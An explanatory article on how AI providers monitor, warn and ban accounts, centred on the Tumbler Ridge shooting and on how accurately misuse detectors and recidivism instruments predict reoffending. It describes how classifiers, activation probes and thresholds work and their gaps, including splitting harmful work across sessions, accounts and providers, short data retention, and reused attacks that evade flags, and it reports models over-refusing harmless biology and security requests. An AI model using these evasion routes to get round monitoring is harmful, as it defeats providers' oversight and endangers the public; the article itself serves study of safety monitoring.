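# Predicting repeat misuse when AI providers monitor and ban accounts

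## What happens when an AI provider bans an account?

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, set rules for how people may use their systems. Software scans conversations for signs of rule-breaking, and employees read some of what it flags. A user who breaks the rules may receive a warning, lose some features or lose the account, and in a few cases the company also tells the police. These sanctions serve partly to penalise and partly to prevent, and prevention depends on a prediction that the person would otherwise do the same again, or something worse. Criminologists have studied predictions of this kind, about what they call recidivism or reoffending, for decades, but AI companies have been making them for only a few years.

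### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the ChatGPT account of a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as possibly breaking the company's rules. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026).

OpenAI then had to decide whether she had broken its usage policies and whether to tell the police, as O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, later explained in a letter to the Canadian government. It decided that she had broken the policies and banned her account. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, The Wall Street Journal reported. Some of them read her messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian authorities, but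 the leaders decided not to. OpenAI's rule for alerting the police required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified planning that met that threshold.

On 10 February 2026 the same user, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an education assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

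After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company's existing system for spotting banned users who come back had missed her. OpenAI reported the second account to the police.

Who overruled whom at OpenAI in June 2025 is now being disputed in court. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought its user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Complaints from September 2026 also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overrode that advice. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had any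 part in the decision. His denial is about who made the decision and why, and does not address the report that employees disagreed.

By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits from victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district, and had asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, but the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The federal government pointed to a digital safety bill, C-34, that would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for conversations about suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety*).

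Most of what the public knows of the conversations comes from leaks and court papers. In September, *Mother Jones* magazine published what it said were exchanges between the shooter and the chatbot but did not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026). The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December the California judge ordered the chat logs to be released on 8 December, except for material on weapons and explosives. Outsiders may then be able to judge how alarming the messages looked.

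The June decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI had only the messages in one account. The police knew more, because they had visited the home several times over her mental health and had once temporarily removed guns from it. The planning that US prosecutors describe in charges against an alleged accomplice took place in private messages on another service, starting in November 2025, five months after the ban. But the employees who raised the alarm did so without hindsight. O'Leary conceded that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the criteria it has since adopted, which implies that the old criteria were too narrow.

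### From flag to appeal

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly describe how they enforce their rules. At both companies, the usual order is a flag, a review, a warning, a restriction or suspension, a ban and an appeal, but an account can skip most of these steps.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists several kinds of software that the company uses to flag content. Classifiers sort text into categories, such as threatening or harmless. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can consider a passage at more length. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden material, and blocklists are fixed lists of things to catch. People outside the company can also report a user. In April 2026, OpenAI suspended an alleged stalker's account on the day it says it first learned of the situation. His former girlfriend sued a day later,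 and her lawyer said that OpenAI had refused to act for months, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an April post mainly about violence, trained staff review what the software flags. They read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag as low risk, find a violation, or pass the case to colleagues for a deeper investigation. OpenAI uses human reviewers because software may detect a worrying signal without grasping what the user meant. But in its general description of moderation, which covers every kind of violation, OpenAI says only that its team "may review flagged content". Some minor sanctions are therefore probably imposed without human review.

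A warning is the mildest sanction. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes it as a chance for the user to change course, with restrictions or permanent deactivation to follow if the violations continue. Users can get a warning for harmful content, attempts to bypass the safety filters, spam, phishing, or just abnormal patterns of use. For some violations, the user has a set time to fix the problem.

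Anthropic also warns people when it believes that their prompts break its usage policy. For customers of its API, which lets other companies build a model into their own products, it ties warnings to set thresholds of violating behaviour across the entire account. One API account may carry messages from thousands of unrelated people, so a customer that gets a warning has to work out which of its own users caused it.

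OpenAI can impose sanctions between a warning and a ban. It can limit a user's access to its products, stop the user from sharing particular content, or hide custom versions of ChatGPT that the user has built. When choosing a sanction, the company considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation, and "past or repeat violations". A past record can count because it makes the new violation more blameworthy, as it often does in a criminal court, or because it is evidence that the user will commit another. Only the second reason involves a prediction, which can turn out to be right or wrong.

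A suspension is temporary, and the account holder may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI may suspend an account if it suspects an intruder has taken it over. Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, including members whose own accounts are in good standing. Any member can ask for a review.

Some acts lead straight to a ban. When OpenAI finds what it calls a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access immediately, and it may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Violence is the clearest case, as the company has "zero tolerance" for people who use its tools to help commit it. For other acts, OpenAI's published categories don't make clear which response to expect. It gives sexual content involving minors as an example of what can bring a warning, but its help page on deactivated accounts lists child exploitation among the grounds for losing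 one. Anthropic's short list of grounds for a ban starts with repeated violations, which suggests that many users get more than one chance, though the company presumably bans users for a first offence if it is grave enough.

Providers sometimes ban a whole network of accounts, since closing only one would achieve little. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the company banned a network of accounts behind a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The operators wrote some of their prompts by hand and used an automated chatbot for other conversations.

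Users appeal a sanction to the company that imposed it. OpenAI asks for the account's details and any context, and promises to reverse the decision if the appeal succeeds. It also warns that it may act against people who submit clearly unfounded complaints. Banned Anthropic users log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. They can also delete the account there and usually export their data, although the export may be incomplete depending on the violation.

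Neither procedure involves an outsider. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a nonprofit that studies AI risks, complained to Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. But courts have begun to intervene. In the stalking case, a San Francisco judge ruled that the man's account must stay blocked and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to the plaintiff's lawyers.

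### Bans that have little to do with harm

People can lose an account for many reasons unrelated to dangerous use. Anthropic bans accounts created from places where it does not offer its service. OpenAI may deactivate users who share an account or API key inappropriately, or who fail to complete an identity or age check. If customers in Italy don't finish the age check within 60 days, OpenAI disables their accounts until they do. Like other online businesses, AI providers also have to deal with stolen payment cards and fake accounts registered in bulk.

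Hijacked accounts make repeat misuse harder to predict because the person using the account is not its owner. OpenAI asks people who appeal to list any charges they do not recognise, with dates and amounts, since a thief may have run up the bill and committed the violations. If so, the account's record is no use for predicting what the rightful owner will do next.

Anyone studying ban statistics has to separate these cases first. A student in an unsupported country who loses an account may well try again the same week, but is no danger to anybody. A count of banned users who return would include both that student and a returning fraudster. Parole researchers have a similar problem, because a single failure rate combines people sent back to prison for a missed appointment with people sent back for a new robbery.

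### Three predictions

When a provider responds to misuse, it may be predicting any of three things, and predicting one well does not mean it can predict the others well.

A warning makes sense only if some users will stop breaking the rules and others will not, so the provider has to predict whether each account will break them again. If the account stays open, the provider is well placed to check its prediction, because any further violation will happen on its own service, where its software may detect it. If the provider bans the account, it cannot observe what the user would have done with it, so it never learns which of its bans were unnecessary.

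Whether a new account belongs to someone the provider has banned is a question about the present. Companies infer the answer from what the two accounts have in common, a practice known as account linking. They can miss a banned user who has returned, as OpenAI did in the Tumbler Ridge case, or wrongly link a new user to a stranger's record. OpenAI found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name was public. The company presumably needed the name to connect the two accounts, though it has described only the order of events.

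The most serious of the three predictions is whether the user will hurt someone offline, and it is the one for which a provider has the least evidence. The provider sees only what people write, and many of them are writing fiction, studying history or simply angry. Any harm would happen where the company cannot observe it, and the company may learn of it from the news. A ban does not remove the risk, since a person without a ChatGPT account can still get a gun. It may even leave the company knowing less, because reviewers get no more messages from the banned account.

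People often conflate these predictions. The woman in the stalking case argued that her former boyfriend, recently out of a mental health facility, would certainly go back to ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. She was predicting both repeat misuse and physical danger, and a court could accept either prediction without the other. In the June 2025 case, OpenAI treated the two questions separately. It banned the user for what she had already written, which required no prediction, and judged that she was not about to attack anyone. It then relied on its detection system to keep her off the service.

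### The vocabulary of prediction

The base rate, a statistic used in judging how good a prediction is, is the share of a population that does the thing being predicted. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and the users of 1,000 of them will misuse the service next month. The base rate is then one in a thousand.

The provider's software gives every account a risk score, which ranks accounts by how likely they are to offend. The provider chooses a threshold, the score at which it acts. Suppose the threshold is 80 out of 100, and the software flags 900 of the 1,000 accounts that will go on to misuse the service. Its sensitivity, the share of real offenders that it flags, is 90 per cent. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent accounts, so its false positive rate, the share of innocent accounts that it flags, is 1 per cent.

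The reviewers have 10,890 flagged accounts, and only about one in twelve belongs to a real offender. Innocent users outnumber offenders by almost a thousand to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistaken flags.

The provider could raise the threshold to 90. Suppose the software now flags 600 of the offenders and 999 of the innocent users. Wrongful flags fall by nine-tenths, but 300 more offenders go undetected. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed offender does and how much a wrongful sanction does, and neither can be worked out by arithmetic.

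OpenAI faces the same trade-off. In her letter, O'Leary promised that the company would periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect violent activity. She also said that a user no longer has to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred to the police. Under looser criteria, OpenAI would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account. It will also refer some people who were never going to hurt anyone, and it told The Wall Street Journal that an unnecessary police visit can distress those people and their families.

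## How does a provider judge a whole account rather than a single message?

The Tumbler Ridge user described gun violence over several days, and OpenAI's staff had to judge those conversations together. Much misuse is visible only when conversations are judged together. Asking about a model of lock is ordinary, and so is asking when an office building empties, but one person asking both in an evening may deserve a second look. OpenAI said in its April post that a message can look harmless alone and still belong to a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. Hackers can exploit this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, a user can build a harmful operation out of steps that are each allowed, spread over different sessions, products and accounts.

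Providers respond with account-level monitoring, which means judging the pattern of use across an account's conversations instead of one message at a time.

### From a message to an account

A provider starts by judging single messages, and cost limits how closely it can look at each. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large language model that reasons about a message judges it best, but is often too slow and expensive to run on everything. Online platforms therefore tend to use small, fast models for most content and save the large ones for unclear cases.

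OpenAI does much the same for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fast classifier decides only whether a message concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a reasoning model works out whether the answer might serve a threat, and which kind, and blocks high-risk answers. For some riskier uses, OpenAI also has classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. If these classifiers detect signs of a harmful answer, the software pauses the text while another check runs. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude that looks for one kind of harm.

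According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, blocking an answer about biology triggers an automated review, and people join the review when needed.

The provider then combines the signals from an account's messages. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, looks at how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and the models' answers, and how severe it is. Google employees may review a project that uses the company's Gemini models if it "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". OpenAI escalates accounts that reach set risk thresholds in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It looks for signs of malicious intent, or for a user who keeps pushing towards something harmful, such as by repeatedly trying to chain together exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws).

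The review an escalated account receives depends on the subject. Trained staff assess accounts flagged for violence, but for biology and cybersecurity OpenAI promises a deeper automated review and, only "in certain cases", a manual one. In those two areas, the automated review may therefore be the only check on a mistaken flag before OpenAI sanctions the account.

A user might hardly notice some sanctions. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter set of refusals, which the company switches on for accounts it considers higher-risk. Those users keep their accounts, but the model refuses many dual-use requests (ones that could help either a defender or an attacker) that it would answer for anyone else. OpenAI can also monitor the account more closely, cut off its access to the most advanced biology and cybersecurity features, or invite the user to apply for a programme for vetted professionals.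 It keeps suspensions and bans for cases of higher concern.

None of these descriptions includes the number of flags that triggers a review, or how long a flag counts against an account. The most specific rule is in OpenAI's guide for developers who build its models into their own products. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, the organisation gets error messages and a warning by email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. Providers have a good reason to keep most thresholds secret, since users who knew them could stay just below them, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the thresholds are sensible.

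### Why one flag cannot be enough

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. An innocent user who sends 1,000 messages has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1,000) of never being flagged, so about 63 per cent of such users get at least one flag. Someone who sends ten messages a day reaches 1,000 in a little over three months, so a provider that banned people at the first flag would soon lose most of its regular customers.

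Now suppose the provider waits for five flags before acting. An innocent user who sends 1,000 messages gets one false flag on average. The chances of getting none, one, two, three or four are about 36.8, 36.8, 18.4, 6.1 and 1.5 per cent. That leaves about a 0.4 per cent chance of getting five or more.

The rule is also good at catching persistent offenders, even with a mediocre classifier. If a user sends 20 harmful messages and the classifier misses two in five, the account still reaches five flags more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But the rule misses someone who asks three harmful questions and stops. A provider therefore has to consider severity as well as the number of flags, so that one request for help with a bombing outweighs a dozen rude stories.

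A plain count also penalises heavy use. An innocent user who sends 10,000 messages has a 97 per cent chance of collecting five false flags, and software using the API can send that many quickly. The provider could count only recent flags, or count flags per thousand messages. But a rate would let an offender hide 20 harmful requests among thousands of harmless ones.

Adding classifiers also raises the number of false flags. If ten classifiers each wrongly flag one innocent message in a thousand, and each makes its mistakes on different messages, together they wrongly flag about one innocent message in a hundred.

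### Errors that repeat

The figure of 0.4 per cent assumes that each harmless message has a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of being flagged. But the causes of a classifier's mistakes persist from one message to the next. A crime novelist may write about poisonings every day, and a classifier that wrongly flags one chapter will probably flag the next. A security researcher who breaks into clients' networks with their permission, to find weak points, will ask the same alarming questions every week.

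Suppose that 1,000 of the example's 100,000 innocent users do work of this kind, and that the classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of their messages but only about 0.08 per cent of everybody else's, which keeps the average at 0.1 per cent. Each user sends 1,000 messages. The specialists get an average of 20 false flags each, and practically all of them reach the threshold of five, as do about 150 of the other 99,000 users. About 1,150 innocent accounts therefore reach the threshold, compared with about 360 if the errors were independent. Almost nine in ten of the 1,150 belong to specialists, who are 1 per cent of the users.

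Raising the threshold does not help the specialists. If the threshold is ten flags, almost all ordinary users fall below it, but more than 99 per cent of the specialists still reach it. A provider that measured only its average error rate would not notice this problem.

The real rates for such users are not public, but several results suggest they are far above average. According to OpenAI's system card, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards on, allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless biology requests. A biologist who asked 100 similar questions could expect about five refusals. A refusal is not a flag, though the same questions may well cause both. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions makes Anthropic's Fable 5 switch the user to an older model.

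In cybersecurity the overlap between good and bad use is larger still. OpenAI tested whether Astra would write proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. The model completed 2.4 per cent of these tasks with the usual safeguards and 92 per cent with the looser settings OpenAI gives vetted defenders. Safeguards strict enough to stop attackers therefore also stop nearly all unvetted defenders.

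A second automated review may repeat the first one's mistake. Kath and colleagues report a finding by Zhang (2025) that chat models trained to be cautious tend to label too much text as abusive across different datasets and prompts. If the classifier and the reviewing model share this bias, their agreement is weak evidence of misuse. A person who reads the whole conversation can notice that a poisoner mentioned in it is a fictional character. But a reviewer may count 20 flags as 20 separate pieces of evidence when all of them come from one misunderstanding.

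OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" for dual-use subjects and that its software may flag valuable defensive work. It therefore lets security professionals and life-science organisations verify their identity and apply for looser settings. This removes the cause of some repeated errors, which changing the threshold cannot do. It does little for a novelist, because the programmes cover biology and cybersecurity, or for an amateur researcher with no employer to vouch for them.

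### How accurate are the detectors?

Outsiders cannot easily test the monitors that AI companies run on their own services, so Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five specialised filters on the market with general models such as GPT-4, which they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. Their prompts covered 11 kinds of harm, and they also disguised them in thousands of ways, for example by encoding the text or wrapping a request in a story.

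The general models did better than the specialised filters. GPT-4 flagged every plainly worded request about physical harm and about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and wrongly flagged only 1.5 per cent of the harmless prompts. LLM Guard, a specialised filter, missed every plainly worded harmful request in nine of the 11 categories. It had learned to recognise familiar tricks for getting round a model's refusals, which a direct question about building a bomb doesn't use. The best specialised filter, NVIDIA's NeMo, relied on a general model, GPT-3.5, and wrongly flagged 18.9 per cent of harmless prompts.

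GPT-4 may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to sort the prompts before human experts reviewed them. All the systems are now old. The test covered single prompts, so it measured only the inputs to a judgment about a whole account.

A more recent experiment on long sessions seems at first to contradict this result. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations at every word or word fragment, for Beam, a model made by their employer, Reflection AI. They trained the probe on more than 50,000 sessions in which an AI agent used tools to work through tasks, some harmless and some harmful. A language model had divided each session into chunks, each a separate request, action or explanation, and labelled most of them harmful or harmless.

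They compared the probe with text monitors, which are language models that read the words instead of the activations. They set each detector's threshold to flag at most about 5 per cent of the harmless sessions in a separate tuning set. On 6,282 new sessions, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of the harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, caught 72.7 per cent.

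For judging accounts, detecting harmful sessions matters more than detecting every harmful chunk. The probe detected 94.1 per cent of the sessions that contained any harm, and Kimi K3 detected 92.6 per cent. One flagged chunk is enough to flag a session, so a monitor can miss many chunks and still identify the right sessions. The probe is better mainly at finding where the harm occurs, which helps a company that wants to interrupt an answer before it finishes but helps less in deciding whose account to review.

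The probe's lead over Kimi K3 in judging sessions is larger at a stricter threshold. When the researchers allowed only 1 per cent of harmless tuning sessions to be flagged, the probe caught 80.2 per cent of the harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 64.9 per cent. Providers probably need thresholds at least that strict. If a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless sessions, and the errors are independent, an innocent user with 20 sessions has a 64 per cent chance of being flagged at least once.

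False positive rates in practice vary widely with the kind of work. At the same 5 per cent setting, the probe flagged 0.56 per cent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users, while Kimi K3, reading whole sessions at once, flagged 0.03 per cent. The probe also flagged 6.9 per cent of the harmless sessions from deployed systems and 19.3 per cent of those supplied by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them. The last figure comes from a small sample and is uncertain by several percentage points. One fixed threshold therefore produced false positive rates more than thirty times apart, as in the cases of the novelist and the security researcher.

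Repeated errors also help offenders. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, and the probe cut the share that succeeded without a flag from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. But for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, at least one successful attack still went undetected. Someone who finds such an attack can use it repeatedly without adding any flags to the account.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the filters that GPT-4 outperformed matched surface patterns, while the probe had far more training data and used a large general model's internal representation of the text. When the probe had only a single request to judge instead of a long session, the general models did better at low false positive rates. Both experiments tested only prompts or sessions, not accounts over months. Their figures also can't give a detector's precision, the share of flagged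 accounts that belong to real offenders, because precision also depends on how rare offenders are.

### What the provider cannot see

Account-level monitoring needs each account to correspond to one person, but an API customer's many end users share a single account. OpenAI asks its API customers to label each request with a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user. It can then block that user instead of the whole company.

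However, the identifiers are optional and do not carry over automatically from one OpenAI interface to another. The company has to send the same identifier each time and stop blocked users from opening new accounts with it. OpenAI also says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a person flagged by mistake may be unable to regain access. Microsoft's tool for spotting abusive end users also depends on what customers choose to send, according to Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)*.

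Providers can miss misuse that develops slowly if they keep conversations for only a limited time. Google keeps the prompts and answers from its Gemini API for 55 days to detect violations, so someone who asks one worrying question a month never has more than two on file. As of September 2025, Google Cloud might log a customer's prompts only after its classifiers had detected something suspicious, and it then kept them for up to 30 days. A reviewer there could not read what came before the first flag. Those earlier conversations might have shown a plan taking shape, or they might have shown that the user was writing a harmless thriller, so their absence can hurt innocent users as well as protect offenders.

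Some customers get more privacy than that. Large Azure customers can apply to modify abuse monitoring, and if Microsoft approves, its employees do not review their flagged content. OpenAI promises some customers that it will not retain their data. Its system card describes the effect on a related monitor, which watches for AI agents that exceed their instructions. If requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can check each one but cannot link them into a sequence. A misuse monitor would presumably have the same problem.

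Providers don't see what a user does on other companies' services. An attacker can ask one company's model to find a flaw and another's to write the exploit, so each company sees only half of the activity. Splitting the work across several accounts at one company has a similar effect unless the company links them.

Anthropic requires more data access for its most powerful models. Customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Google Cloud must agree to have their prompts and answers kept for up to 30 days and shared with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. That is long enough to reveal a burst of hacking, but a 30-day record would not have covered the eight months between the Tumbler Ridge user's first ban and the attack.

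## How well can reoffending be predicted?

Even with a complete record of an account, a provider would have to predict what the user will do next. Criminologists have made similar predictions for almost a century, mostly for parole boards and courts, and have checked many of them against what people later did. Their instruments rank people by risk clearly better than chance, but none has been much more than moderately accurate.

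### From parole tables to COMPAS

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons. He sorted them by 21 facts, such as the type of offence, the number of associates and nationality. If the people in a category had broken parole less often than average, everyone in it got a point. A person's score was their total points, and people with higher scores had broken parole less often. Burgess seems to have chosen the points and checked the scores on the same 3,000 cases, which makes any scoring method look more accurate than it will be on new cases.

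In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas and concluded that the formulas usually did at least as well. Later reviews have mostly agreed. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis that pooled 41 studies and found that statistical methods reliably beat people at predicting a range of outcomes, including violence.

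Many modern instruments are still scored checklists. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) covers ten areas of a person's life, including criminal history, friends and drug use. Static-99 assesses sexual offenders, mainly using fixed facts such as past convictions. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts consult before trial, uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record, and needs no interview.

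COMPAS is one of the most common instruments in the United States. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, its developers developed it from the LSI-R in the 1990s, and defendants now answer 137 questions after arrest, such as how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Software turns the answers into separate scores from 1 to 10 for violent reoffending and for reoffending of any kind. The company that owns COMPAS does not publish the formula.

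### What an AUC of 0.70 means

Researchers usually report the accuracy of a risk score as its AUC. Pick at random one person who went on to reoffend and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that the reoffender had the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = Pr(s₁ > s₀) + ½ Pr(s₁ = s₀)

Here s₁ is the reoffender's score and s₀ is the other person's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gizmodo reported that the company behind COMPAS has called 0.70 the "increasingly accepted" standard for well-designed instruments in criminal justice.

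Given one person who will reoffend and one who will not, an instrument with an AUC of 0.70 ranks the two in the wrong order three times in ten. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10 per cent of the people who will not reoffend catches about 29 per cent of those who will. A threshold that wrongly flags only 1 per cent, which an AI provider with millions of innocent users might require, catches about 6 per cent.

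The AUC measures only how well the scores rank reoffenders above non-reoffenders. It stays the same if all the scores are twice as high as they should be, so it cannot show whether they are calibrated. It also does not reflect the base rate.

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) is the largest review discussed here. It pools 73 samples from 13 countries, covering 24,847 people, of whom 23.7 per cent offended over an average of about four years. It covers nine instruments, including the LSI-R and Static-99 but not COMPAS or the Public Safety Assessment. The median AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 depending on the kind of offence, and was 0.72 for violence.

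Fazel and colleagues then treated everyone rated moderate or high risk as a predicted offender. The violence instruments identified 92 per cent of the people who later became violent, but rated only 36 per cent of those who stayed non-violent as low risk. In the median sample, 41 per cent of the people predicted to be violent went on to be violent. The figure was 23 per cent for sexual offences and 52 per cent for crime of any kind.

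The instruments were better at identifying people who were safe to release. In the median sample, 91 per cent of those rated low risk for violence did not become violent, compared with about 68 per cent of all the people assessed. The reviewers therefore suggested using the instruments to screen out low-risk people, and advised against basing detention or release on them alone. Instruments that leave the final rating to a professional did about as well as those that calculate it.

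According to the same review, doctors use scores of similar accuracy to predict heart disease, but a mistaken prediction of violence can keep someone locked up. Newer evidence is no more encouraging. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of people discharged from secure hospitals and found mixed evidence that the instruments work. Static-99 had an AUC of 0.64, and the lower end of its margin of error was close to 0.5, the value for guessing.

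### People against formulas

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) tested whether COMPAS, which journalists had already accused of bias against black defendants, predicted reoffending better than untrained people. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, with details such as age, sex, current charge and criminal record. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

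The volunteers were right 62 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65 per cent of the time. Police had rearrested 48 per cent of the defendants, so someone who always predicted no rearrest would have been right 52 per cent of the time. Dressel and Farid also fitted simple formulas to the data. One that used the seven facts the volunteers saw was right 66.6 per cent of the time, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* Another that used only age and number of past convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS.

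In their reply, Lin and colleagues accepted this result but showed that it depended on conditions that made prediction unusually easy. The volunteers in the original experiment learned after every answer whether they had been right, which a judge rarely finds out. About half of the defendants had reoffended, so reoffending was not a rare event that the volunteers might overestimate. The descriptions of the defendants also contained little besides the most useful facts.

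Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people, who made 32,250 predictions across four sets of cases. On the original set, volunteers who got feedback scored 64 per cent and COMPAS scored 65 per cent, much as before. Another set tested predictions of violent crime, for which police had rearrested only 11 per cent of defendants. COMPAS scored 89 per cent on this set, while volunteers scored 83 per cent with feedback and 60 per cent without it. Those without feedback expected far too much violence, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate.

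COMPAS's 89 per cent accuracy is no better than that of a rule that nobody will be violent, so Lin and colleagues also compared rankings. They added details such as work, education and drug use to the descriptions of a group of people on probation, 9 per cent of whom later went to prison. The researchers' own formula made good use of the extra details, but the volunteers did not. The half of the group that the formula rated riskiest included 80 per cent of those who went to prison, compared with 74 per cent for the LSI-R and 58 per cent for the volunteers.

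Professionals such as judges and parole officers may make the same mistake as these volunteers. In a study of parole in New York State, Laqueur and Copus estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, which implies that it kept many low-risk people in prison. Nobody can observe what those people would have done if released, so the estimate relies on similar people whom the board did release. An AI provider likewise cannot observe what the accounts it bans would have done if they had stayed open.

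### Can language models do better?

Advanced machine learning is still rare in crime risk assessment, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions. The review suggests that these methods help most with text, audio and video, whereas most risk assessment tools use a short table of facts. For data in tables, the choice of method matters little. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) compared several popular machine-learning methods on a wide range of recidivism problems and found them equally accurate.

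Large language models can read documents that are left out of the tables used to train conventional models. *Computational Clinical Judgment* (Laqueur and Copus, 2026) tested seven of them by giving them the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asking how likely each person was to be rearrested. Without being trained for the task, OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than a conventional model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 facts about each. But with only 113 hearings, the gap between two models has to be wide before anyone can rule out chance. The reasons GPT-5 gave for its predictions also did not reliably explain them, so a parole board, or an AI company hearing an appeal, could not safely give them to the person concerned as the grounds for a decision.

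*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a less successful attempt. A language model made predictions about defendants from the same table of facts that an ordinary statistical model used, so it could add only its general knowledge of crime, and its predictions turned out not to be useful. None of the facts in that dataset helped much in predicting who would reoffend, not even criminal history, which usually matters most.

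The two results are compatible if the benefit comes from new information in the text rather than from better analysis of old information. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. It studied about 2,600 residents of low-security facilities in the American Midwest for people with criminal records and drug or alcohol problems. As part of their therapy, the residents sent each other more than 200,000 short notes of praise or correction. About a quarter of the residents were back in prison within three years.

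The information authorities had about residents before they arrived predicted this barely better than guessing. When Nath and colleagues added a language model's numerical summary of the notes, the AUC rose to between 0.70 and 0.72. Everyday conduct therefore contains predictive information that a person's file may lack. But the improvement was large partly because the files in this case were nearly useless, and it only raised predictions to the level of COMPAS.

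Some instruments in use could still be improved. RisCanvi has been used to assess prisoners in Catalonia since 2009, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) presents models that were significantly more accurate. The paper also reports that many models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Whether a prisoner is classed as dangerous may therefore depend on which of several equally accurate models the prison chose.

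### Why accuracy levels off

Dressel and Farid tried to predict reoffending more accurately than COMPAS by using more data and more complicated methods, but failed. "Every time we kept reaching this accuracy level of about 65 percent," Dressel said in Route Fifty's *Study* (2018).

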